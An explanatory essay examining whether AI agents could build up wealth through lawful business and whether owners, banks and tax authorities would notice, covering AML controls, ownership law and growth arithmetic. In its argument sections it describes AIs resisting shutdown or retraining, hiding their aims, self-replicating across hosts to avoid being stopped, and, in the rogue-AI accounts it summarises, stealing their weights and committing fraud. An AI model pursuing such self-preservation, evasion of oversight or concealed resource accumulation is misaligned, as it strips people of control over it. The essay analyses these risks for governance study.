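# Can AI systems build up wealth through lawful business?

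## What lawful earning by an AI means, and the rules that money passes through

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a goal in ordinary language, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Most agents today run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. An agent that can write advertisements, answer customers and pay suppliers can do much of the work of a small business. This raises the question of whether an AI could build up large wealth through ordinary, lawful trade, and whether banks, tax authorities and courts would notice and could do anything about it.

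The instruction that starts such a business can be very short. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) borrow an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. An agent is given some starting capital and told to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform". The agent has to do the rest. Early agents could neither hold money nor spend it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists efforts to change this, some through cryptocurrency and others through bank accounts and existing payment networks. These systems for moving money are called payment rails.

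An AI-operated business is one in which an AI system makes the daily decisions about product, price, spending and customers, whoever owns it. This includes a shop that an AI runs while its human owner only collects the profit, but not a shop whose human manager makes the decisions with advice from a chatbot.

### Why lawful money is a separate worry

Lawful earning means income from legal activities, paid by customers who get what they agreed to pay for, with taxes paid and any necessary licence held. An agent might also get rich by stealing from people's accounts or selling goods that do not exist, but that is a different problem with different remedies. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives a rather mundane example of lawful business. An agent doing market research for a start-up needs data that is not public, so it contracts with a data provider. If the provider takes the money and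 delivers nothing, the agent demands a refund or takes the provider to court.

Victims of theft complain, but satisfied customers of a lawful business have no reason to, and the police have no offence to investigate. Most financial controls exist to catch crime, above all money laundering. A module for lecturers from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describes money laundering as the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise where they came from. Its example is a drug trafficker who buys a restaurant and mixes the drug profits with the restaurant's own. Without the drug money, the restaurant would be the sort of business that anti-laundering controls leave alone.

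Terrorist financing is an important exception. It can begin with clean money, according to *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* by the Egmont Group, which links national agencies that receive reports of suspicious payments. Terrorists care less about hiding where money came from than where it is going. So the controls can reach lawfully earned money when its destination is criminal, but they help much less when the destination is also lawful, as it would be if an AI spent its profits on more computing power.

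An AI that earns money is a concern mostly because of what money buys. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that money and energy are useful to an AI whatever its goal is, and that an AI cannot run without computing power. Money also buys human work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a platform on which agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. This is alarming only if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and nobody can yet rule that out by inspection. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty to writing a contract. Neither a contract nor the specification of a goal can cover every contingency, so developers cannot be sure what their agents are really optimising.

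An AI business that starts out lawful can also become unlawful. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent which adjusts its methods to raise revenue may drift into spam or fraud if they pay better than honest work, even though nobody designed it to. This is a reason to worry about lawful AI-operated businesses, but once an agent turns to crime, victims complain and the controls apply, so an agent that stays honest for years is harder for the authorities to deal with.

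### Three kinds of owner

How much of this matters depends on who is behind the business. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes, for example, a program that collects news stories from the web, sorts them by topic, emails them to paying subscribers and signs up new subscribers through an online form.

Suppose first that the newsletter has an attentive owner who reads the financial records and decides what happens to the profit. Qu and colleagues would call her the agent's sponsor, because the accounts, computing power and payment rails are hers and she can end the business just by stopping the program or revoking its passwords.

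Now suppose she becomes an absent owner. Her name is still on the bank account and the company papers, but she has not looked at either in two years, and the program goes on choosing stories, setting prices and paying for servers. Fagan describes how a large company might reach the same point without anyone being careless. Directors may rely in good faith on subordinates who know more than they do, and once software outperforms the human specialists, supervising it may shrink to checking that it is up to date, just as people use a pocket calculator without checking its answers by hand. This is a forecast, and Fagan concedes that no corporation today does without managerial discretion, but it makes the absent owner look like a plausible end point of ordinary delegation.

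Finally, an AI may have no owner, or none that anyone can find. Fagan imagines that the record of who owns the newsletter is lost. The program would keep running, because its operation doesn't depend on that record. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose argument Fagan takes up, describes another way an AI could end up without an owner. Agents can create further agents without any human telling them to, and Cowen suggests that nobody owns the new ones. A developer might also deliberately sever the link between an AI and its owner. Fagan thinks property law could assign owners to most such systems, and that the problem is small at present because owners usually come forward to collect their profits.

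When the tax office sends a letter, an attentive owner reads it and answers. An absent owner also receives it, but must first find out what the business has been doing, and the AI may already have replied if it handles the correspondence. If the AI has no owner, the tax office has no one to write to. Attentive and absent owners are in much the same legal position, since each can be the accountable principal, the person or company that answers for what an agent does. The absent owner lacks knowledge of the business but can regain it in an afternoon.

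### Owning wealth and controlling it

An owner can be absent because ownership can be separated from control, as companies have long done. Shareholders own the firm but let managers decide what it buys and sells, because managers who can use their judgement can react to events that fixed rules don't cover. Fagan gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price, who would have to miss the bargain when the market fell. In return for their freedom, human managers owe the company duties of loyalty and care, and shareholders can sue them. An AI manager has the same freedom, but shareholders can't sue it.

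AI-controlled wealth is money or property whose use an AI system decides in practice, even if a person or company legally owns it. The newsletter's bank balance is a clear example when the owner is absent. She may withdraw all of it tomorrow, but until she does, the program decides where it goes. If she reviews the spending and sets limits that the program works within, the same balance is hardly AI-controlled at all. AI control is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change without any document changing.

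Cryptocurrency further separates control of money from ownership. Qu and colleagues explain that whoever holds a cryptocurrency wallet's secret key controls the wallet, without needing an account in a verified person's name. Software that holds the key can therefore spend the money, but whether it owns the money depends on legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. Adult humans and companies have legal personality, but AI systems do not, and courts look instead to the people who build, deploy or operate them.

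Two kinds of reform are under discussion. Hadfield and Koh describe one that would require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company who answers for all its actions. They see a difficulty with this, because the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an agent told only to make money may act in ways no one could foresee. The other reform would give agents legal personality and assets of their own, which a court could seize. Arbel and colleagues propose a compromise in which humans own a company and AIs run it, and the company holds property and can be sued in its own name. Whether an AI could already get a similar result through existing company forms is legally disputed.

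### The controls on money

Money from an AI-operated business is subject to the same controls as any other money. When a company opens an account, the bank must verify the customer's identity, a process known as "know your customer" (KYC). It must also identify the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company or account. The usual way to hide that person is to name a nominee, who lends a name while someone else gives the orders. An AI-operated business doesn't need a nominee, because it can truthfully name its human shareholder without the bank learning that an AI sets the prices and spends the money.

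Nothing comparable exists for agents themselves. Hadfield and Koh remind economists that even human identity is partly a legal invention. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames to make taxation easier, and firms today must register with a state before they can sue in its courts, but agents have no such register. Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie every action of an AI to a human principal, which they compare to KYC. They expect this to be harder than KYC because starting another copy of an AI is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company, and because users who fear liability will prefer agents that are difficult to trace.

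Identity checks are part of a wider set of anti-money-laundering duties, under which banks and similar firms must know their customers, keep records, monitor transactions and report anything suspicious. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012) sets the international standard in its *Recommendations*, last amended in June 2026. Each country puts the standard into effect through its own laws. FATF has extended it to firms that deal in cryptocurrency, and in 2022 added definitions of nominee shareholders and directors. These duties fall on firms, so if an agent alone holds the key to a wallet, no bank checks who controls it or where the money comes from, at least until the money passes through an exchange or another firm with these duties.

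When a transaction looks linked to crime, the firm files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. Under the US rule for banks, in the online federal code eCFR, the grounds for a report include money that comes from illegal activity, an attempt to disguise such money, and an attempt to evade the reporting rules. A bank must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that is out of character for the customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation. The FFIEC's manual for bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act), applies the duty to attempted transactions as well as completed ones.

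The ground most likely to apply to an AI-operated business is unusual behaviour, and it would apply because the activity was odd, not because an AI ran the business. A bank expects a newsletter to take in subscriptions and pay for servers. If the same account began to buy property, the bank might well ask why, and a plausible answer could settle the matter. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, says in its filing instructions that they are confidential. The customer does not learn of a report, and outsiders cannot look up whether a bank has ever filed one about an AI-operated business.

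Tax reporting works differently because it doesn't depend on suspicion and ordinarily covers lawful income. A business declares its income, and banks, employers or sales platforms often separately report what they paid out or processed, so the tax authority can compare the two. But this system needs a taxpayer. Fagan describes a hypothetical tax-filing service with no discoverable owner, which pays no tax, undercuts its competitors and gradually displaces them. This hardly counts as lawful business, since a business that doesn't pay the tax it owes is breaking the law even if its customers are satisfied.

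### Four questions

Whether an AI could grow rich lawfully involves four questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether it can earn. This requires meeting the break-even condition, which means that expected revenue at least equals all the costs of running the agent. To become wealthy, the AI has to earn far more than that. The second is whether it can hold what it earns, through either legal title or practical control. An AI might have practical control without legal title.

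Whether anyone would notice an AI building up wealth depends on what they would have to notice. A business that obeys the law files tax returns and has a bank account, so somebody has a record of the money. Noticing that an AI decides how to use the money is much harder, and noticing that the AI has aims of its own is harder still. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from using "notice" in these different senses.

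An attentive owner could immediately stop an AI from building up wealth, without going to court. The authorities can use freezing, forfeiture or dissolution, but these are slower. Freezing temporarily bars anyone from moving an asset but doesn't change who owns it. Forfeiture permanently transfers property to the state because of its link to an offence, which an honest business has not committed. Dissolution legally ends a company, after which its assets are distributed or pass to the state.

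Optimists think that building wealth through business leaves records at every step, and that those records lead to people a court can reach. Arbel and colleagues go further and see wealth as a way to influence the AI itself, because an agent that needs its assets has a reason to avoid fines.

Pessimists reply that the records show an ordinary business under a human name, so no one has a reason to look closer. According to Qu and colleagues, by the time anyone does, the agent may be paying its own costs and running copies of itself with several hosting companies, and its owner may have lost interest or disappeared.

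The evidence is uneven. Some of it consists of arguments and economic models about what would follow if agents reached a certain level of skill. Simulated businesses and benchmark jobs measure that skill, but without real customers. Field trials, in which an agent does business with real money and customers, are closer to ordinary business, as are the few cases of agents observed earning or holding money outside any experiment. The evidence on how an AI could hold money, and how others could notice or stop this, comes mostly from company and property law, the rules of payment firms, and data on what tax offices and banks receive. Enforcement cases also show which assets courts have frozen or taken, and on what grounds.

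## The arguments for visible wealth and for unnoticed wealth

Optimists and pessimists both expect AI systems to become good at business, and both accept that a business leaves payment records. They disagree about who will examine those records and about what an AI with money will want to do next. Each position combines premises from several authors, most of whom were writing about larger subjects such as conflict between humans and AIs, so an author who supplies one premise may not accept the others.

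### The optimist argument

1. An AI that trades lawfully leaves records with its customers, its bank and the tax office.
2. Governments can regulate a business that pays tax and needs licences.
3. An AI that can get what it wants by trading has less reason to take it by theft or force.
4. So wealth that an AI earns lawfully is easier to find and limit than wealth it steals, and an AI that is allowed to earn is less dangerous.

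The claim about records rests on the bank and tax rules that apply to every business. The idea of regulating an AI through its property comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). Salib and Goldstein, who wrote *How to Count AIs* with a third author, also argue that an AI able to trade has less reason to attack, as does the AI researcher Matthew Barnett.

Unlike a thief, a lawful business can't hide from everyone, because its customers have to be able to find it. One objection is that the records name the human owner and not the AI. Optimists can answer that nobody needs to know who sets a newsletter's prices to tax the $2 million it takes in each year or to ask where the money went. That is a fair answer to the worry that a fortune could be hidden, but a poor one to the worry that the owner of a visible fortune has stopped paying attention to it.

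Salib and Goldstein want to tie rights to duties, much as companies that sell shares to the public must publish their accounts. An AI could own property and enforce contracts, but it would have to accept human oversight of any attempt to improve its own abilities, and it could not invest in weapons or political influence. To make these duties enforceable, the AI might have to disclose information to regulators, log how it used its computing power, and hand over copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ordinary damages would be too small, because an AI that quietly buys more power often harms nobody at the time. They would instead base the penalty on how much the breach helped the AI towards a position where nobody could govern it. Because such duties concern what the AI buys, they could apply to honestly earned money, unlike most anti-laundering controls.

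In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to spread faster than regulators can adapt. They point out that human employment is subject to a minimum wage, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems face few equivalent rules or costs.

Another difficulty is that the duties would bind only AIs that the law recognises. An AI that runs a business in an absent owner's name already decides how to use the money. If it came forward, it would gain legal title, but it would also have to keep logs and answer to a regulator, so a misaligned AI might prefer to stay unrecognised. The law can offer protection from the owner in exchange, but whether that is enough depends on how likely she is to come back.

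### Trade instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans on its own. They expect such an AI to be somewhat misaligned by default. A version closer to its owner's wishes would be worth more, so the owner has a reason to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AI has a reason to resist. They model this as a game, with illustrative payoffs, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

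| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans do better by attacking, whether or not the AI attacks. Their payoff is 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI leaves them alone, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. The same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would not solve it, because if one side broke the treaty and won, nobody would be left to enforce it.

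Courts can enforce small bargains, however. In the model, each side gains 3 from every contract that both honour, and they can then trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 contracts each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by a successful attack. So an AI with the right to make contracts and keep what it earns from them would give up future earnings by attacking.

This sum gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later gains counted for less, the two sides would generally just need more exchanges. That is true only if both sides are very patient. Suppose each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it. Then even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − *d*) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade daily, they can discount the future by about 20% a year and still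 prefer peace, but if they trade once a year, they can hardly discount it at all. Any risk that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience, so an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has little reason to value trades far in the future.

Patience does not rule out war either. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack as well, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when contracts are available. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they think legal rights would help by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

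The model also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use the standard economics of comparative advantage to argue that even an AI better than people at every task might hire them, because its own time could be worth more elsewhere. Similarly, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant will do it for $300, so she hires him even though he is slower.

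They concede that this has limits. If humans and AIs both need the same scarce input, such as energy, keeping humans alive may cost the AI more than their work is worth. An AI with practically unlimited time and computing power would have no reason to hire anyone. In either case, the AI would again have more to gain from seizing what humans own.

### What AIs might do with property rights

Barnett's case for granting AIs legal freedoms concerns a period when some AIs have aims of their own but are not yet strong enough to take over by force. For example, an AI of roughly human ability might want as many paperclips as possible. Theft or fraud would be a bad plan, because people would switch it off if they caught it, and it would get no more paperclips. If the law let it own property and make contracts, it could work for money and buy paperclips openly. Otherwise, it would have to pretend that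 it doesn't want paperclips, or escape. Barnett would therefore let such AIs own property and sell their work, within limits, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they want.

The main objection is that an AI will consider deception whenever it wants something others don't want it to have, no matter what the law allows. For example, an AI that may own property and wants paperclips could buy more of them if it also evaded tax. Barnett answers that people have conflicting aims too and mostly live in peace, because laws and customs make cheating a poor strategy. Critics respond that most people also have a strong wish to fit in, which an AI may lack.

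If they are right, trade gives an AI a reason to obey the law only if somebody would notice a violation. That would weaken the optimist argument, because the claim that AIs will prefer trade would depend on detection and so couldn't make up for weak detection.

Barnett also differs from other optimists in that he can accept a future in which AIs lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and influence, provided that humans keep their rights and are not impoverished. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which lost its dominance although many aristocrats prospered. He largely accepts the pessimists' prediction and disputes only whether it is bad, so his argument will do little to reassure someone who thinks humans ought to stay in charge.

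Salib and Goldstein treat the growth of AI wealth as a danger. They say that an AI with property rights could use its money to buy data and computing power and make itself more capable. They argue that rights would increase the danger only if three conditions were all met. First, the AI would already have to be a serious threat but still have something to fear from a fight. Second, it would have to be able to use its rights to become more powerful. Third, it would have to become so powerful that it neither feared humans nor gained anything by trading with them. They conclude that rights would more often reduce the risk, because in their model an AI that met the first condition would attack anyway if it had no rights.

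That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that conflict is the default. Someone who expects AIs without rights to mostly keep doing what their owners ask would see little conflict for rights to prevent, and would count the extra wealth as added risk.

Taking the rights back might also be difficult. Salib and Goldstein regard this as the best argument against granting them too early, since AIs would by then be part of everyday economic life. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which recommends the rights, argues that AGI workers could speed up economic progress on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution, but that their lack of property and contract rights stands in the way. If that is correct, a government that later withdrew the rights would give up a great deal of growth.

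### The pessimist argument

1. AI systems could earn a great deal of money quickly.
2. The records of an AI-operated business do not show that an AI makes the decisions.
3. Lawful activity raises no alarm.
4. People who profit from AI-operated businesses will defend them.
5. Many small businesses can add up to a fortune that no single record shows.
6. So AI-controlled wealth could become large before anyone able to limit it saw a reason to do so.

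The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Holden Karnofsky argue that AIs could get rich fast. Karnofsky adds that human names on the paperwork would make the danger hard to detect. Kulveit and colleagues explain why prosperity might keep people from worrying and why those who profit would resist controls. The point about small businesses is an inference from Karnofsky's figures for the number of AIs and from Kulveit and colleagues' claim that humans could lose influence without any plot.

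Bostrom's argument is about an AI far more intelligent than any human. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* reports that he thinks such an AI could quickly generate vast wealth for itself or for human allies. Karnofsky, who wrote that essay, thinks large numbers of AIs would be enough even without superior intelligence. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and each copy might have the skills of a highly paid engineer or financial trader. The copies could use their earnings to rent more hardware and run still more copies. Karnofsky thinks they could end up with an economy of their own at least as large as the human one.

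The arithmetic gives the number of workers, but their income depends on what people will pay for their work. Hundreds of millions of equally skilled copies would compete with one another, and with copies of the same model run by other people, until the price of their work fell towards the cost of running them. An AI might then do an enormous amount of work and save almost nothing. The company that built the copies also owns them at first, so it receives their wages unless it has lost control of them or has let them keep the money.

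Money may also buy more after AGI than it does now. Today a rich person who wants to achieve something difficult has to find talented people, who are scarce, hard to judge from outside and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Blue Origin, the space company that Jeff Bezos founded in 2000, had more money than SpaceX for most of its history and still fell far behind. Once AI can replace human workers, anyone with enough money can rent as many copies of the best AI as they like. This argument is mostly about people, and its usual conclusion is that those who own capital when AGI arrives will keep a permanent advantage. Each dollar would also buy more for an AI that earns its own money, but humans start with nearly all the dollars, so they would also have more to compete with.

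Some well-known accounts of rogue AIs have little bearing on lawful business, because the money in them comes from crime. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI called Sable steals its own weights from the company that built it. It then gets the use of 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, by some mixture of stealing cryptocurrency, defrauding banks, blackmailing people and diverting other people's computers. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimated in 2024 what rogue agents might earn, but its estimate assumes that they capture a share of a fraud market, so it doesn't support the lawful route either. Crime suits an AI on the run, which needs computing power at once and has no accountable principal to open a bank account. An AI with an absent owner has less reason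 to turn to crime, because it has a bank account and more time.

Karnofsky's scenario also includes crimes such as blackmail and hacking, but one part of it could be legal. AIs give human allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies rent servers and buy property on which the AIs can run. He writes that the authorities might find the danger very hard to detect because the property officially belongs to humans. This is the best case for the claim that records conceal an AI's control, since the owner knows what is going on and chooses not to tell. But allies are also a risk to the AIs, because they can talk to a journalist, quarrel with each other or keep the money, and an AI without legal personality could not sue to get it back. The absent owner is less of a risk in one respect, because she does not know what is going on and so cannot reveal it.

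### Why people might not object

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. An AI that chooses suppliers and investments faster and better than a manager gives its owner an advantage, and a rival that checks every choice falls behind. Eventually AI labour becomes too fast and complex for people to oversee closely. All of this can happen legally, with the owners' full approval and without any AI plotting it.

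The argument is weaker if oversight is worth paying for. An unsupervised agent can lose its owner's money as easily as make it, and a lender or an insurer may refuse to deal with a business that no human checks. Companies already pay for auditors, who slow them down, because investors trust audited accounts more. So competition will push out the checks that cost more than they save, and it is hard to know in advance which ones those are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while humans lose influence. If progress stalled while agents still made expensive mistakes, owners would have good reason to keep watching them.

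Kulveit and colleagues also explain why a shift in economic power might not feel like a crisis. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so people shape the economy by working and by shopping. If AIs did most of the work and made most of the decisions, people could still grow richer in absolute terms, through shares or government payments, while having less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They think visible prosperity could mask it, since the usual statistics would look excellent.

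Shareholders in an AI-operated business still have legal power over it, because they can vote to replace the AI or sell their shares. In practice, that power depends on whether they know enough to want a change, and they have little reason to investigate while profits are rising.

Those profits also give people a reason to defend the businesses that earn them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, companies that gain from replacing people with AI will use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy will then make them richer. They also argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, and no longer by taxes on its citizens' work, has less need to keep its citizens content. Tax makes AI-operated businesses visible to the state, as the optimists argue, but it also gives the state an interest in their success.

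Governments sometimes act against their own revenue, as when they restrict the sale of tobacco even though they tax it. AI-operated businesses would also have enemies, including the human firms they undercut and the workers they replace. Owners who defend a profitable AI usually do so because they want the profits, and the AI no longer controls any money they take as dividends. The greatest risk comes from owners who leave all the profits in the business to grow, which is quite normal for a successful young company.

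The last step in the pessimist argument is that many ordinary incomes can add up to a large one. Ten thousand AI-operated firms that each make $100,000 a year would together make $1 billion a year, though no single tax return would look remarkable. Whether this matters depends on what the firms do with the money. If each runs on a separate AI with a separate aim, the money is spread across ten thousand small businesses with no common purpose. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate, in which case the money works like a single fund. Many of the firms might well run on copies of the same model, which would make similar choices without communicating. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans would lose influence over the economy if AIs made most of its decisions, whether or not the AIs agreed with each other. Optimists can fairly ask for evidence of coordination before they accept Karnofsky's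 version. The version without coordination is harder to rebut, but it describes a slow change in the whole economy, in which no particular AI has to be rich.

### Earnings and oversight

Much of this disagreement depends on two quantities that nobody can determine by reasoning alone. One is how much an AI-operated business earns beyond its costs. Karnofsky's copies become a rival economy if each earns well over what it costs to run, but if competition removes that profit, they remain a large workforce with no wealth. The same figure matters in Salib and Goldstein's model, because an AI that makes almost nothing from trade gives up almost nothing by abandoning it.

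The other is how often oversight fails. Suppose an owner looks at her business once a year and has an even chance of noticing that the AI is using money in ways she never intended. The AI has about a 3% chance of going unnoticed for five years. If her chance of noticing is only one in ten, that rises to 59%. Even at 3%, about 300 cases would go unnoticed among ten thousand firms whose AIs behaved this way. The true number could well be higher, because the calculation treats each year's check as independent, and an owner who misread the accounts last year will probably misread them the same way this year.

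## Models of growth: costs, reinvestment and competition

To become rich through trade, an AI-operated business has to earn more than it costs to run, put the surplus back into the business, and keep doing so for years. The first requirement starts from the break-even condition, and Qu and colleagues divide its cost side into five parts, measured over the same period as the revenue, such as a week:

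*expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries*

Inference is running the AI model, which hosting companies usually charge for by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Tools are outside services the agent pays for, such as bulk email. Cloud costs are rent for servers and storage. Transaction fees are the price of moving money. Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency in mind, but a shop that takes cards pays such fees too. Retry costs are what the agent spends on failed attempts.

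The cost of failed attempts can make a business unprofitable. Suppose each attempt at a job costs $3 and the customer pays $5, but only for good work. An agent that always succeeds makes $2 a job. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per payment on average, so it spends $6 to earn $5 and loses $1 a job.

A lawful shop also has costs that the formula leaves out, such as stock, advertising and refunds. And because the condition concerns an average, an agent that meets it can still run out of money in a bad month and be unable to pay for its server, so it needs savings before it spends money on growth.

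Reports of what agents earn often leave out what they cost. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, and a different system that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a continuous week. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 left for all other expenses.

### Self-funding and independence

Qu and colleagues describe four levels an agent can reach. At the first, a sponsor pays its bills. At the second, the agent controls its own funds and breaks even, but it still depends on a particular host or account, so whoever controls that can stop it no matter how much money it has. At the third, the agent runs copies of itself in several places, and the group survives if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. At the fourth, it also revises its own methods and code when markets or platform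 rules change. *On the Loose*, an essay that takes up the idea, predicts that fully independent agents will exist sooner or later.

These levels describe how hard an agent is to stop, which has little to do with how rich it is. A fourth-level agent might earn just enough to pay for its servers. An absent owner's newsletter is at the first level because all the accounts are hers, but it could have millions in the bank. Independent agents may also have to share their income. Qu and colleagues expect the first agents that copy themselves to pay some of their earnings to the developer, since developers want to profit from them, and money paid out this way can't finance growth.

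Qu and colleagues accept that self-funding is too hard for agents now, but they point out that an agent doesn't have to be good at everything or profitable all the time. It could fund itself from one narrow line of work, and as running costs fall, more lines of work will become profitable. This is a good answer to the objection that no agent will ever fund itself, but a much weaker argument that agents could get rich, because a narrow line of work has few customers, and an agent that earns money only occasionally must cover its running costs from savings in between.

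Another objection is that cloud companies, platforms and governments will block such agents. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries and hold its money in cryptocurrency, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". They are probably right that such agents could exist, but how much wealth AIs could control depends heavily on how common they are. An agent may survive a marketplace closing its account, but it loses the customers it had there. And an agent that moves its servers abroad to evade a rule that still binds it is no longer doing lawful business.

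They add that even a few such agents could matter, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. But malware doesn't need a paying customer for each new copy.

### How fast money compounds

*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contains a plain version of the growth argument. Agents that earn more than they spend can survive, those that survive can copy themselves, and the copies will spread into every economic niche. Its author calls the scenarios parables and not predictions, but the underlying arithmetic is that of compound interest. If a business reinvests everything it earns, the time it needs to reach a target is

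*months = ln(target ÷ start) ÷ ln(1 + monthly net return)*

where ln is the natural logarithm and the net return is the month's profit, after all costs, as a share of the money in the business. At 10% a month, $1,000 becomes $1 million in about 73 months and $1 billion in about 145. A tax of 21% on profits, the US federal rate for companies, lowers the return to 7.9% and moves the first date to about 91 months.

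| Monthly net return | Months from $1,000 to $1 million | Months from $1,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 145 |
| 7.9% (10% after tax) | 91 | 182 |
| 5% | 142 | 284 |
| 2% | 349 | 698 |
| 1% | 695 | 1,389 |

The rate of return matters far more than the starting sum or tax. Starting with ten times as much capital saves only two years at 10% a month, and tax adds only a year and a half to the time it takes to reach the first million. At 2% a month, reaching the first million takes 29 years.

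A return of 10% a month more than triples the money every year. Small businesses sometimes manage that for a while, but hardly any keep it up for twelve years. Medallion, a fund that the investment firm Renaissance Technologies runs with computer models, is famous for returning 34.2% a year from 1988 to 2005, according to Institutional Investor's *Medallion to Become a Close Knit Fund*. That is about 2.5% a month. At that rate, $1,000 takes more than 23 years to become $1 million.

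A business can shrink even when its average return is positive. If it gains 60% one month and loses 40% the next, its average monthly return is 10%, but it shrinks by 4% every two months, because 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96.

The rate of return is also likely to change as an agent's capital grows. An agent that runs continuously at a dollar an hour costs $720 a month. With $1,000 in capital, it would have to earn 82% a month before that cost to have a 10% return, or $100, left. With $100,000, the same running cost is less than 1% of its capital. The early months are therefore the hardest, unless the agent sells work that needs almost no capital or somebody else pays for the computing.

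### Running out of customers

The same growth rate can come from copying. If a new copy of an agent costs $1,000 to set up and each copy makes a profit of $100 a month, spending the profit on new copies increases their number by 10% a month. The group would have a thousand copies when it was worth $1 million and a million copies at $1 billion, when it would have to make $100 million in profit from customers every month.

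A newsletter about planning decisions in one city might have 2,000 possible subscribers. Once they have all signed up, reinvesting profits in the newsletter won't bring in more. The business may still be very profitable, but its profits no longer compound. If it makes a profit of $10,000 a month, it will take a little over eight years to save $1 million and more than 8,000 years to save $1 billion.

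The obvious remedy is to start another newsletter, and then a different kind of business. Hadfield and Koh explain why an AI might be better at this than a human firm. Firms become harder to manage as they grow, partly because people communicate slowly and some shirk. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could design them not to shirk. What an agent learns in one business may help it in another, and an improvement to one copy can go to all of them. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that operate across many industries.

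If that happened, demand in any one market would hardly limit an AI's growth. But these advantages favour firms that already have a lot of data and many agents at work. A start-up with $1,000 that rents its model from a developer has neither, and it competes with everyone else who rents the same model.

### Rivals with the same model

Karnofsky's millions of copies would drive down the price of their own work, but two sellers are enough to do that. Suppose two agents translate documents, and each job costs them $2. If one charges $10, the other can charge $9 and take all the customers. The first then drops to $8, and so on until the price is barely above $2 and neither makes much profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. It tends to keep identical agents near break-even, which Qu and colleagues treat as a threshold that agents cross as their earnings grow.

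AI may make competition erode profits faster, through both buyers and sellers. Hadfield and Koh note that AI shopping agents can compare far more offers than a person would, so an overpriced seller loses customers sooner. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares markets of AI agents with high-frequency trading, where programs race to exploit small price differences in fractions of a second. It also cites early studies in which more capable agents negotiated better deals, so a business with a better model than its rivals could keep some profit. That advantage probably would not last long, because Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the best ones within about a year.

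Cheaper inference doesn't solve the problem either. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of between 3 and 1,000 a year, depending on the task and the level. If only one of the two translators could cut its cost from $2 to 20 cents, it would make a large profit. When both can, competition pushes the price towards 20 cents and customers keep the savings. Qu and colleagues are right that falling costs let agents break even in more kinds of work, but they also make it easier for competitors to enter that work.

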